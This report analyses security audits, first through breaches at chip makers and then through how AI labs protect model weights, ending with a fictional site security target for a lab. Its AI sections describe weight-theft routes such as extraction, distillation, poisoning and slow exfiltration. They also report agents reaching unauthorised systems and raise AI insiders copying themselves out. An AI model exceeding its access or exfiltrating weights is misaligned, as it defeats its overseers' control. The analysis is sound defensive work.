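Estonians use their identity cards to sign contracts and vote online, with private keys held on the card's chip. The chip should generate these keys itself, so that no copy ever exists outside it. In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, Parsovs (2020) found that the manufacturer had generated some keys outside the chip and loaded them afterwards. In several cases it had put the same private key on different people's cards, so they could have impersonated each other.

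He also found a manufacturing flaw. The cards used RSA keys, which are made from two large secret prime numbers. A card's public certificate contains the product of its two primes, and anyone who can factor that product can work out the private key. In practice nobody can, because the primes are hundreds of digits long. Some certificates, however, contained a corrupted product.

For example, the product of the primes 53 and 61 is 3,233. If a fault changes one digit and the certificate shows 3,333, the number is no longer the product of two large primes but of 3, 11 and 101, and small factors such as 3 and 11 are much easier to find. A corrupted number hundreds of digits long may also be easy to factor if the attacker is lucky. In one case this led to the full recovery of a private key.

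This was a failure of integrity, because the plant departed from the procedure that customers relied on. It did not require a break-in. Change control, which requires someone to approve and record each departure from the normal process, should have stopped it. It is not established whether the plant had a site certificate at the time.

An auditor who watched the machine load keys into cards could have compared what it did with the written procedure. But only some cards were affected, so the auditor would have needed luck to see the shortcut. For example, if the plant took the shortcut on ten of its 250 working days in a year, an auditor who watched the machine on one random day would have a 4% chance of seeing it. Checking the machine's records would be more reliable, if the plant kept them honestly.

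Parsovs could spot cards that shared a key without visiting the site, by collecting public certificates and comparing them. For faults that show up in the finished cards, a check like this is cheaper than an inspection and covers every card instead of one day's production. It wouldn't have helped NXP or Gemalto, because copying a file doesn't change it.

The Estonian cards also had a flaw that no site audit could have caught. On 30 August 2017, researchers warned the Estonian authorities about the chips in almost 750,000 cards, as Schneier, in *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card*, recounts. The flaw, known as ROCA, was in software from the German chip maker Infineon. To save time, the software chose primes with a particular structure:

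*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

*M* is a fixed product of many small primes, and only *k* and *a* are random. This leaves far fewer candidate primes than there should be, so an attacker with enough computing power could work out a private key from the public one. In November 2017 Estonia blocked the certificates of 760,000 cards, according to ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* (2017). Better walls, guards and firewalls at Infineon would have protected the faulty software from theft and tampering, but the chips would have been just as weak.

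### The TSMC leak

The case at TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, involved trusted employees. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors arrested six people over secrets from its 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. One of them had worked for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chip-making machines to TSMC. Fortune (2025) reported that Tokyo Electron dismissed an employee of its Taiwanese subsidiary over the case.

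The central figure was Chen Li-ming, an engineer who had left TSMC for that subsidiary. According to WOKV's summary of the judge's reasons, he used his friendships with former colleagues to get the material. He photographed and copied it so that Tokyo Electron could make better bids for TSMC's business. The judge thought he mainly wanted to do well in his new job.

On 27 April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison under Taiwan's National Security Act and Trade Secrets Act. Taiwan News reports that three TSMC engineers received six, three and two years, and that a Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended ten-month sentence. The court also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million, about $5 million, and suspended the fine for three years. The Online Citizen's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer 10 years over leak of advanced 2nm chip* (2026) attributes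 the fine to poor supervision. In May the subsidiary said it would accept the ruling, according to Lee's *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling* (2026).

It is unclear whether a site certificate covered the people and buildings involved. Even if TSMC had certified factories, they might not have been the relevant ones. Makers of security chips generally use older, cheaper processes rather than the newest one, so they would have had little reason to ask for a 2-nanometre line to be certified.

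The MSSR's ban on photography, its limit on access to people who need it, and its two-person rule for critical material all apply here. An auditor can check whether guards collect phones at the door and whether an engineer's account can open more files than the job requires, but can't predict which engineer will leak information as a favour to an old friend.

Three TSMC employees took part, more than the usual threat model allows for. The attacker wins over a single employee in the SSTs for San Jose, Norderstedt and Gothenburg, and in Sii's SST for Gdańsk. If three employees collude, even the two-person rule may fail. An evaluator who follows the SST's list of threats has no particular reason to test for such collusion.

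The prison sentences may do more to prevent this kind of theft than any inspection could. They give an employee who is asked for a favour a strong reason to refuse, but only where a court can reach both the employee and the person asking.

### Counting breaches

Known breaches are an odd sample, so these four cases are weak evidence that audits don't work. They became public through an airline's security consultants, a leaked archive, a doctoral researcher and a criminal prosecution. In the Estonian case, the certificates happened to be public, and Parsovs spent years studying the subject. According to the University of Tartu, he collected information from hundreds of news articles and experimented with real cards for his thesis. Most chip plants have never had that kind of scrutiny.

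The sample doesn't include breaches that audits prevented. When a fence deters a burglar, or an intruder who reaches the office network finds no way into the development network, there is usually nothing to report.

Breaches can also take years to become public. The Gemalto operation took about five years, and NRC reported the NXP intrusion more than three years after it ended. German site certificates last for about two years, so a certificate can expire before outsiders learn of a breach that happened while it was valid.

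A fairer test would compare how often certified and uncertified sites suffer breaches. Possibly nobody has ever done this, and the numbers are against anyone who tries. Suppose, generously, that certification halves the risk, from 4% to 2% a year, and that a researcher follows 40 sites of each kind for five years. That makes 200 site-years in each group:

| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
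| Breaches per site per year (invented) | 2% | 4% |
| Expected breaches in five years | 4 | 8 |
| Expected breaches that become public, if a quarter do | 1 | 2 |

A difference between four breaches and eight could easily be chance. The expected gap is 4, and its standard deviation is about √(4 + 8) ≈ 3.5. The researcher would have to follow the sites for 15 years for the gap to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. If only a quarter of the breaches become public, it would take 60 years.

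Even then, certified and uncertified sites would differ in other ways. Sites apply for certificates because they handle things worth stealing, so they probably attract more capable thieves. They also have more cameras and logs, and may detect breaches that other sites would miss. Both effects would make certified sites look less secure than they are. But companies that can afford certification can also afford good security staff, who would lower the risk with or without a certificate.

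The four cases therefore show that companies with certified sites can still suffer long intrusions. They can't show whether certification makes sites safer.

### The case for audits

The best argument for audits is that companies change things in order to pass. GlobalFoundries spent several million euros on security and IT in Dresden over the two years before its first certificate. A customer's request for better security would probably have achieved less. The company had a commercial reason to seek the certificate, which allows the factory to make chips for payment cards, digital identity documents and similar products, according to *GloFo fab gets BSI certification*.

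The spending is evidence of effort, but no one knows which attacks it stopped, and the supplier might have made some of the upgrades without the certification. The two years of upgrades overlapped with the intrusion into the network of NXP, the customer that pushed for the certification, so a company can demand strict security from its supplier while its own files are being stolen.

Gemalto's account offers some support too, if it is true, though GCHQ's slide contradicts it. The attackers got into the office networks, but the company found no sign of them in the networks that held SIM keys and passport data. Site auditors insist on this separation because someone will sooner or later break into an office network. On this reading, the separation worked, and the agencies had to go after keys in transit because they couldn't get them at the source.

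Of the four cases, the two external attacks went through logins shared across a company and transfers between companies, which are where site evaluations are weakest. No public account of how the secrets got out involves walls, guards or shredders. It seems more likely that physical security works well enough to make thieves look for another way in than that it doesn't matter much. If so, a site that relaxed it would soon face burglars again.

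Certification bodies could improve the evidence without waiting 60 years. When a company with certified sites suffers a breach, they could investigate whether the attackers reached any of those sites and publish the answer, even if they kept the details secret. ANSSI had an obvious opportunity to do this with NXP. It certified the server cage at Norderstedt again on 29 January 2021, about a year after the intrusion ended, and the evaluator presumably asked what had happened there. *Akquinet Hamburg* (2021), ANSSI's public entry, gives the level, the three requirements and an expiry date five years later.

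## What does an AI lab have to protect, and from whom?

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights. During training, the lab's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model's answers are good, then save the weights as files. Anyone who copies those files can run the model without repeating the training.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), made the case for guarding these files and gave the field most of its vocabulary. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. But running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would also need the architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together), but might be able to work it out from the weights.

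Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on rented computers without the lab's filters or monitoring, and the lab can't recall the copy or disable it by changing a key. A stolen chip layout is harder to exploit, because the thief still needs a factory to make the chip or months in a laboratory to find a weakness in it.

### How large the files are

RAND estimates that the weights of a frontier model are terabytes in size (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). It based this on an outsider's June 2023 estimate for GPT-4, and expected later models to be much larger.

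The size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. An invented model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. How long a thief needs to copy it over a network depends on the connection:

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
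| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years |

Model weights are stored in large files, so a lab can give itself more time to notice a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them.

The limit must leave room for the model's answers, though. Suppose a popular service produces a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each. A limit high enough to allow that output would let a thief who could disguise weights as answers take two terabytes in less than six days. A model that only a few hundred researchers use could work under a much tighter limit. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about this control. Some considered it extremely useful and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use, perhaps because they were picturing different services.

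### Where the copies are

RAND considers five environments in which a lab has to protect a model:

- training, when the weights are spread across a large number of processors;
- research on the trained model, such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose);
- internal use by the lab's own staff;
- public use, when customers send questions over the internet;
- use on another organisation's premises, where that organisation runs the model itself.

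Each copy of a model's weights adds machines that hold them and people who look after those machines. Labs also save intermediate versions during training so that a crash doesn't ruin the run, and a late version may be nearly as valuable as the final one. RAND lists targeting additional, less secure copies as one way to steal a model. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, researchers' machines and laptops sometimes still held weights, although the speaker expected labs to confine weights to data centres.

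The data centre may belong to someone else. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, planned in October 2024 to audit its cloud environments regularly, according to a policy page that it keeps up to date (Anthropic, 2026). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes safeguards against misuse that also apply in "third-party environments", with some technical differences. A cloud provider's staff control the doors, guards and hardware, so a lab that rents computers depends on people it didn't hire. NXP had a similar arrangement at Norderstedt, but its servers fitted into one locked cage, while the computers that train a frontier model can fill whole halls.

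### Methods, code and data

A lab's methods would help a rival build its own models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to these methods. It defines an algorithmic insight as a technique or know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new way to select training data or to improve a model after its main training.

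By one estimate, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it halves three times in two years, so a rival that was two years behind and stole the missing methods could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing it would otherwise need. The rival would still need chips, data and capable engineers, whereas stolen weights are ready to run. But it could use the methods again for its next model.

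Limits on outgoing data do little to protect methods. Some methods can be described in a few sentences, and workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an important one could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Even the code for a complex training system may be small. If it has 50,000 lines averaging 40 bytes each, it totals 2 MB, which could be sent over the slowest connection in the table above in less than three minutes.

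As their main remedy, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose giving each person only the part of the secret they need (compartmentalisation). This is harder in a research group than in a chip plant, because researchers make progress by discussing each other's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a lab may protect its weights strongly and its methods much less.

Labs often collect training data from public sources or buy it from companies that also sell to others, so it is a less exclusive secret. Tampering may be a greater danger than theft. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want labs to isolate and screen all outside data, because an attacker could plant material that sabotages the model or makes it misbehave later. They admit that no available screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

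### Five categories of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC), meaning the resources behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same five categories:

| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
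| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | A crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, with a state's resources | A year | $10 million | An ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | One of a leading state's few top-priority operations |

RAND's categories describe an attacker's whole operation, including bribery and burglary as well as hacking, whereas attack potential rates a single attack on a product.

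Insiders are hard to place on this scale because they have far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate but may already have access to the weights. RAND puts both groups in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures differ.

The budgets also make state attacks look more expensive than they are. An intelligence agency may spend years developing a way into a common piece of software, then use it against many targets, so each further operation costs little. RAND mostly assumes the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret. A lab would find it much harder to defend itself against its own government, if that government were willing to use its powers against domestic companies.

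### Ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine classes. Four of the classes are conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing a real employee's login (as the intruders at NXP did), breaking the access control system, and finding a way around it.

Two more classes involve physical access and access to data or networks that seem out of reach. RAND's examples include planting a small device in an office, picking up the faint signals that computers give off, armed break-ins and military takeovers. Another class covers suppliers, whose software, equipment or staff may give an attacker a way in. RAND's human intelligence class includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. The TSMC case also belongs in this class, since the engineers leaked secrets to a former colleague.

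The last class consists of attacks specific to AI, two of which need no break-in. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many questions and uses the answers to reconstruct some or all of its weights. In distillation, the attacker trains a different model to imitate the answers. Securing the data centre can't prevent either attack, because the attacker may be a paying customer. The experts agreed that nobody knows how well the attacks in this class work.

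RAND combined the opinions of the experts it interviewed to rate how feasible each method is for each category of attacker. The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, and least about what states can do. Eight of the methods are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook all eight.

As with the ways into a building, spending more on one class doesn't make up for neglecting another.

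### What the security levels require

RAND matches each category of attacker with a security level (SL). A lab at SL3 can probably stop OC3 attackers, and one at SL4 can probably stop most OC4 operations. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

The levels are cumulative. SL1 and SL2 mostly consist of good ordinary practice, such as prompt software updates, two-factor logins and encrypted storage. Protection against insiders begins at SL3, where the cost and inconvenience also start to rise:

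| | SL3 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Where weights are stored | In a few centrally managed places, on dedicated devices | On a network with no outside connection, except for weights in production use |
| Access | Through software that makes copying hard, with approval from several people | Under supervision, for everyone |
| Suppliers | About as secure as the lab itself | The lab itself or an extremely reliable source |
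| Independent layers of defence | Two | Eight |
| Government benchmark | American rules for sensitive but unclassified information | Protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence |

SL4 has four independent layers of defence and moves important protections, including the limit on outgoing data, from software into hardware. Where possible, labs at this level use confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. This would be especially useful in a rented data centre. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, but in 2024 it wasn't ready for routine use with AI models.

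They disagreed about much else at the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, but others considered such a reduction unnecessary or impractical.

Even a lab that meets a level may lose its weights, because the definitions only require it to stop most operations. Suppose a lab at SL4 has a 95% chance of stopping any one OC4 operation. If it faces ten, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. According to RAND, the most capable states can each run more than 100 operations of this kind a year, though not all against the same target.

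RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It presented its lists of measures as a guide for security teams, not a compliance standard, so an inspector would need more exact criteria to pass or fail a lab.

### Plans for SL4 and SL5

Several later projects try to make the higher levels achievable. For the step from SL3 to SL4, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a running model's work to detect weights being stolen, so that a secret theft would take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for an American national effort to reach the top level.

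RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a purpose-built SL5 facility for running trained models. It would use data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components work as designed. The drawbacks would include limited connectivity and software that operators can't readily change.

The most detailed plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, data centre operators and chip suppliers. In the group's preliminary draft standard of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues describe a technical team of 100. They want labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore focuses on work that takes years, such as constructing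 buildings and getting chip makers to change their designs.

Under the draft, a lab would develop and run its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside. The weights and every system that reads them directly would stay in "weight enclaves" within that network. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would limit how much data could leave, even if every other defence failed. The enclaves would run only approved software, and nobody could bring a wireless device into the secure areas.

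Each enclave would have to fit inside one facility and have no direct network link to any other. Staff would move larger amounts of data on encrypted drives, which brings back the problem of protecting goods in transit. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

The draft prohibits outside connections and doesn't explain how a lab could still sell access to such a model over the internet. Its main example is a lab close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a lab to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. For a lab that depends on revenue from customers, the restriction would be very expensive.

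Some of the technology needed for SL5 doesn't exist yet. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the computer's main processor, and manufacturers of AI chips don't claim that their chips resist physical attacks. A private employer can't investigate job applicants as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether company background checks can ever be enough for SL5.

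The draft adapts American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, but the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve the facility. This may be practical for a first draft, though it would give outsiders less assurance than a Common Criteria site certificate, which at least requires an evaluator from another company.

### What Anthropic says it has in place

Labs publish some of their security measures in their own policies and reports. Anthropic's statements show how these have changed:

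| Date | Statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Several people must approve access to weights, and most research tools should work without direct access | Non-binding plan, with many measures already in place |
| 14 May 2025 | The company's ASL-3 security standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state | Policy in force |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 protections are active for the model Claude Opus 4 | Company's own report |
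| 29 April 2026 | The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an outside review of its risk reports | Policy in force |

ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's own scale, which also covers misuse by customers. In its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people must authorise access to the model weights, and employees' computers run only approved programs. Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary".

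ASL-3 doesn't cover the same attackers as RAND's SL3, though the two are easy to confuse. RAND gives a senior member of the research team as an example of an insider in OC3, the category of attacker that SL3 should stop. ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders, so whether it covers that person depends on whether Anthropic considers them sophisticated. Before May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the change as a minor revision, and it may have altered little in practice. But Anthropic made it the same month it declared the standard active, and a buyer or regulator would want to know about it.

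The protections also apply to particular models. Anthropic activated them before deciding whether Claude Opus 4 needed them, and reserved the right to turn them off if the model didn't, so the same servers could be under stricter rules one month than the next.

Anthropic lists audits among its ASL-3 measures, and in 2024 it planned to hire outside teams to attack its systems. Both are useful, but the public has to rely on the company's account of them. In 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in Anthropic's governance, gained the power to ask for outside reviews, but an outsider who reviews a risk report may never visit a server room.

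Anthropic has been fairly open about its limits against attacks by states. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it recalled its early expectation that some later safeguards would be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve alone, such as making models highly robust against misuse by states. It had hoped to be coordinating with governments by the time such safeguards were needed.

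### Leaks and unauthorised access

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites news reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

Most other reported incidents involve access to a lab's systems. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. Training methods can leak through internal messages even if no one accesses the weights.

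The same article describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026. On the day Anthropic began releasing its Mythos Preview model to selected users only, an unauthorised group reached it using access meant for an outside contractor. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, because the lab can close the account and leave the group with only the answers it has already received. But contractors' accounts could lead to more sensitive systems, and the lab can't supervise a contractor's staff as closely as its own.

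The article rates the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, which is its own judgement and not based on an inspection. The April incident doesn't disprove that rating, since RAND's levels concern the theft of weights, but anyone assessing a lab at SL3 should ask how the lab checks its suppliers' access.

### Insiders that aren't people

Labs increasingly use AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their agents had reached systems they were not authorised to access. The labs had already given them computers and tools, so no outside attacker had to take control of the agents or steal a password.

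RAND's 2024 categories cover human attackers and the organisations behind them. Thiergart and colleagues add AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab, and class them as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect many defences against states to help against such models too, but their first draft has no measures specifically for them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an AI assistant that can read a lab's entire codebase may reveal restricted information to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

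A limit on outgoing data works equally well whether a person or a model is sending it, but many personnel measures don't carry over to AI agents. An agent has no references to check, and the threat of prison, which might deter an engineer at TSMC, presumably wouldn't deter it. Under the two-person rule, at least one approval would have to come from a person who understands what the agent is asking to do. If a lab let one agent propose an action and another approve it, and both ran on the same model, they might share the same fault.

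## What would a site certificate for an AI lab have to say?

An AI lab that wanted a site certificate would start by writing a Site Security Target (SST), as a chip plant does. Under the Common Criteria guidance, a site can span several organisations, which suits a lab that rents servers. The site can also serve products that don't exist yet, so a lab could apply before training the model it wanted to protect.

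The short SST below was written for this report and describes a fictional lab called Example AI. It leaves out most of the justifications a real evaluator would expect.

### Boundary and assets

The site's full name is "Example AI: research floors, Training Hall B and serving cages 4 and 5". The name is clumsy, but a shorter one would suggest that the whole company had been certified.

| Location | Inside the boundary | Work there | Outside the boundary |
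|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Two floors of a shared building | Researchers write code and control training runs from terminals that store no weights | The other floors, where sales staff work |
| Training cluster | Hall B, which the lab owns, with its storage and network equipment | Training, fine-tuning and storage of intermediate versions | Hall A, which holds no weights |
| Serving | Two locked cages in a cloud provider's data centre | Computers run released models for customers | The provider's other halls, and the customers |

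The cages resemble the one at Norderstedt that NXP used for its servers and ANSSI certified. The Joint Interpretation Library makes a manufacturer responsible for all the resources it uses, whoever owns them. So if an evaluator found a broken lock on a cage, Example AI would have to get it fixed.

| Asset | Protect it from | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, including intermediate versions and backups | Theft and alteration | Critical |
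| Keys that decrypt the weights | Theft and alteration | Critical |
| Training code and methods | Theft and alteration | Sensitive |
| Results of test attacks on the lab | Theft | Sensitive |
| Training data | Alteration | Restricted |
| Used drives | Theft | Same as the data they held |

The weights are "critical" rather than "very critical" because a thief can run them on rented computers, without the specialised tools needed to use a stolen chip design.

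### Threats and objectives

| Attacker | Asset | Harmful action | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state's hackers with an employee's stolen login | Weights | Copy them over the network | Staff cut the connection before a full copy has left |
| A researcher and an administrator working together | Weights | Carry them out on a drive | Nobody can attach a portable drive to a machine that holds weights |
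| The cloud provider's technician | Weights | Removes a drive from a cage | The drive is unreadable without the lab's keys, and the lab notices that it is missing |
| A supplier of training data | Training data | Plants harmful material | Staff record the source of all data and screen it before use |
| An AI agent working for a researcher | Weights and access rights | Copies weights or gives itself more access | Each agent has its own account, and only people can extend its access |
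| An employee who is leaving | Training methods | Keeps copies of files | The lab recovers all devices and closes all accounts on the last day |

The second threat involves two insiders, a case that the four real SSTs described earlier leave out.

The last objective is the weakest, because a researcher who hands back a laptop still remembers how the training method works. Under the Common Criteria guidance, an operator has to show that its objectives remove a threat, sufficiently diminish it or mitigate its effects, so it can acknowledge in its SST that some risk remains.

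### Requirements

Example AI claims to withstand high attack potential and to meet these requirements:

| Requirement | What it covers at Example AI |
|---|---|
| ALC_DVS.2 | Security of the office, hall and cages, with a justification |
| ALC_CMC.4 | Version control for code, data and weights |
| ALC_CMS.5 | A list of tracked items that includes security flaws and development tools |
| ALC_LCD.1 | A life cycle that runs from collecting data to destroying the last copy of the weights |
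| ALC_OUT.1 (invented) | A limit on outgoing data |

The lab leaves out ALC_DEL because it doesn't deliver models to users. It also leaves out ALC_TAT, which is meant to establish that development tools give consistent and predictable results. A compiler normally gives such results, but two training runs with the same code may produce different weights.

ALC_OUT.1 is necessary because an SST can't contain functional requirements, which describe what a product does. The lab therefore can't write one for a processor that encrypts its own memory or for network hardware that limits traffic, and has to present the traffic limit as a feature of the site. The invented requirement might read, "Staff shall detect and stop any large transfer in less than half the time needed to copy the smallest protected model." To test it, the evaluator could send a file of random numbers out of Hall B without warning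 the security team and time the response.

A strict evaluator might reject ALC_OUT.1 as unnecessary, because ALC_DVS.2 already covers every measure that the site needs. Example AI would then have to treat the limit as one of its ALC_DVS.2 measures and describe it in confidential documents, which readers of the certificate wouldn't see. The lab couldn't avoid this by inventing a whole class of requirements for AI, because the Common Criteria guidance restricts every SST to requirements from ALC, even though it also explains how to check a new class.

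Finally, the SST has to state what the site needs from others. Example AI expects the cloud provider to escort its own technicians, report every entry to the cages within an hour and leave all used drives for the lab to destroy. If the provider's contract doesn't include these duties, the evaluator can identify the gap before visiting the data centre.

### What carries over

The best argument for borrowing the site certification method is that many of the MSSR's rules suit an AI lab with little change, because a chip design office also guards a large file that thieves would like to copy.

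| Fit | Existing rule or check | Use in an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Carries over directly | Asset inventory | One entry for every copy of the weights |
| | Need-to-know | Researchers can use a model without being able to open its files |
| | Two-person rule | Two people must be present for any direct access to weights |
| | Leavers | The lab closes accounts and badges without delay |
| | Traceable destruction | The lab accounts for every drive that has held weights |
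| | Logical stop layer | Office terminals store no weights, so a strong login can replace a strong wall |
| | Checks at the joins between sites | The evaluator compares how Hall B sends a model with how the cages receive it |
| Needs rewriting | Wall resistance against guards' reaction time | Copying time against detection and response time |
| | Ban on remote access to critical material | An exception for customers' questions |
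| | Life cycle that ends at delivery | Life cycle that ends when the lab destroys the last copy |
| | Attack potential | A description of the attacker's people, time and money |
| | Background checks | Tests and limited permissions for AI agents |
| No counterpart | None | A cap on the amount of data that may leave |
| | None | Protection against customers who copy a model through its answers |
| | None | An insider that runs on the very weights it might steal |

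An inventory of weights would be long. If Example AI saves a version every six hours during a 90-day training run, it makes 360 versions. If it keeps one in ten and backs each one up once, it has 72 copies before the model has any customers. The Joint Interpretation Library's example inventory gives each asset's location, format and backups. An evaluator could pick ten entries at random and ask to see the files, then search the storage for large files that have no entry.

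The requirements for destruction also carry over, but only for hardware. In the MSSR's examples, a site shreds hard disks into pieces no larger than 10 square millimetres and solid-state drives into pieces no larger than 1. The lab can count drives just as a chip plant counts rejected chips. It can't count copies of a file that way, because the inventory won't include copies made secretly, and deleting a copy leaves no physical scrap to check.

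When the lab moves a finished model from Hall B to the cages, the evaluator has to check both ends of the transfer, as in splicing. The Joint Interpretation Library requires a site to encrypt and sign data in transfer if both secrecy and integrity matter. For high-security goods, it suggests splitting a consignment and sending the parts by different routes. Example AI could put half of the encrypted file on each of two drives and send them in separate vans. A thief who stopped one van would get only half the file and couldn't read it. The evaluator would still need to ask who holds the keys and whether staff at the cages check the signature before loading the model.

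The existing rules don't cap how much data can leave a site. The closest they come is an example of a typical high-security area, where only certain people may send data out and the site logs what they send. A thief who logs in as one of those people could still send everything.

The rules offer even less protection against model extraction and distillation, in which customers copy a model by asking it questions. The MSSR warns that individually harmless documents can become sensitive in large numbers, and the same is true of a model's answers. But a site evaluator has no way to judge how many answers are too many, so the certificate should state that it doesn't cover these attacks.

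### Copying time as a stop layer

The rule for buildings is that a wall must hold for longer than the guards take to arrive. For a network, the lab can replace the wall's resistance with the time it takes to copy the weights. If *S* is the size of the file, *B* the speed of the connection, *d* the time it takes to detect the copying and *t* the time it takes to stop it, the condition is

*S* / *B* > *d* + *t*.

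Copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

Suppose that Example AI needs six hours to notice an unusual transfer and confirm the theft, and two more to find and cut the connection. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief finishes copying the file almost six hours before the lab cuts the connection. At 10 megabits per second, the thief has only 36 gigabytes after eight hours, or 3.6% of the file.

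The result depends as much on the lab's reaction as on the connection:

| Detection and response (assumed) | 1 gigabit per second | 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes, with automatic shutdown | Pass | Pass |
| Eight hours, with staff on call | Fail | Pass |
| Up to 31 days, with monthly log checks | Fail | Fail |

The last row is realistic for a site that relies on the MSSR's monthly log check. The Joint Interpretation Library requires sites to detect intruders in their rooms immediately. It sets no such deadline for unauthorised activity on computers, though it expects sites to identify breaches promptly. With monthly checks alone, the lab would have to limit the connection to about 3 megabits per second, compared with about 278 if it reacted within eight hours.

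Automatic shutdown, which the MSSR lists as a measure for emergencies, would make even the fast connection acceptable, because the thief would get only 75 gigabytes in ten minutes. But a false alarm could interrupt a training run or cut off paying customers, and after a few false alarms the lab might be tempted to make the alarm less sensitive. An evaluator should therefore ask how often the alarm has gone off and whether anyone has changed its settings.

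The calculation leaves out several ways to steal a model:

- **Partial copies.** A burglar who gets halfway through a wall has nothing, but a thief keeps every gigabyte that has already left. Someone who takes 36 gigabytes on each of 28 occasions has the whole terabyte. The lab must limit the total over months, across all its connections.
- **Compression.** A thief may be able to store each weight less precisely and accept a somewhat worse model. If this shrinks the file to a quarter, the copying times fall to 33 minutes and 2.3 days.
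- **Carried-out disks.** A drive that writes a gigabyte per second holds the full terabyte after 17 minutes, and the network limit has no effect on it. Locked ports and spot checks at the exit can help, and the MSSR's examples include both.

Very slow theft is a problem too. At 100 kilobits per second, a terabyte takes about two and a half years to steal. One of the MSSR's examples mentions payment schemes that keep logs online for three months and offline for a year. If a lab did the same, it would have deleted its logs from the first year of the theft by the time the thief finished. A tight limit on transfer speed gives the lab more time to notice the theft, but only if someone is checking for it.

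### When the secret is the product

A site evaluator checks whether a manufacturer protects its secrets well enough to keep the product secure in use. A stolen chip layout matters because it helps someone attack the chip, but stolen weights don't make the lab's own model any less secure, since it works as before. The Common Criteria guidance defines a site's assets as things whose damage would probably harm the product. A strict reading of that definition could exclude the theft of weights.

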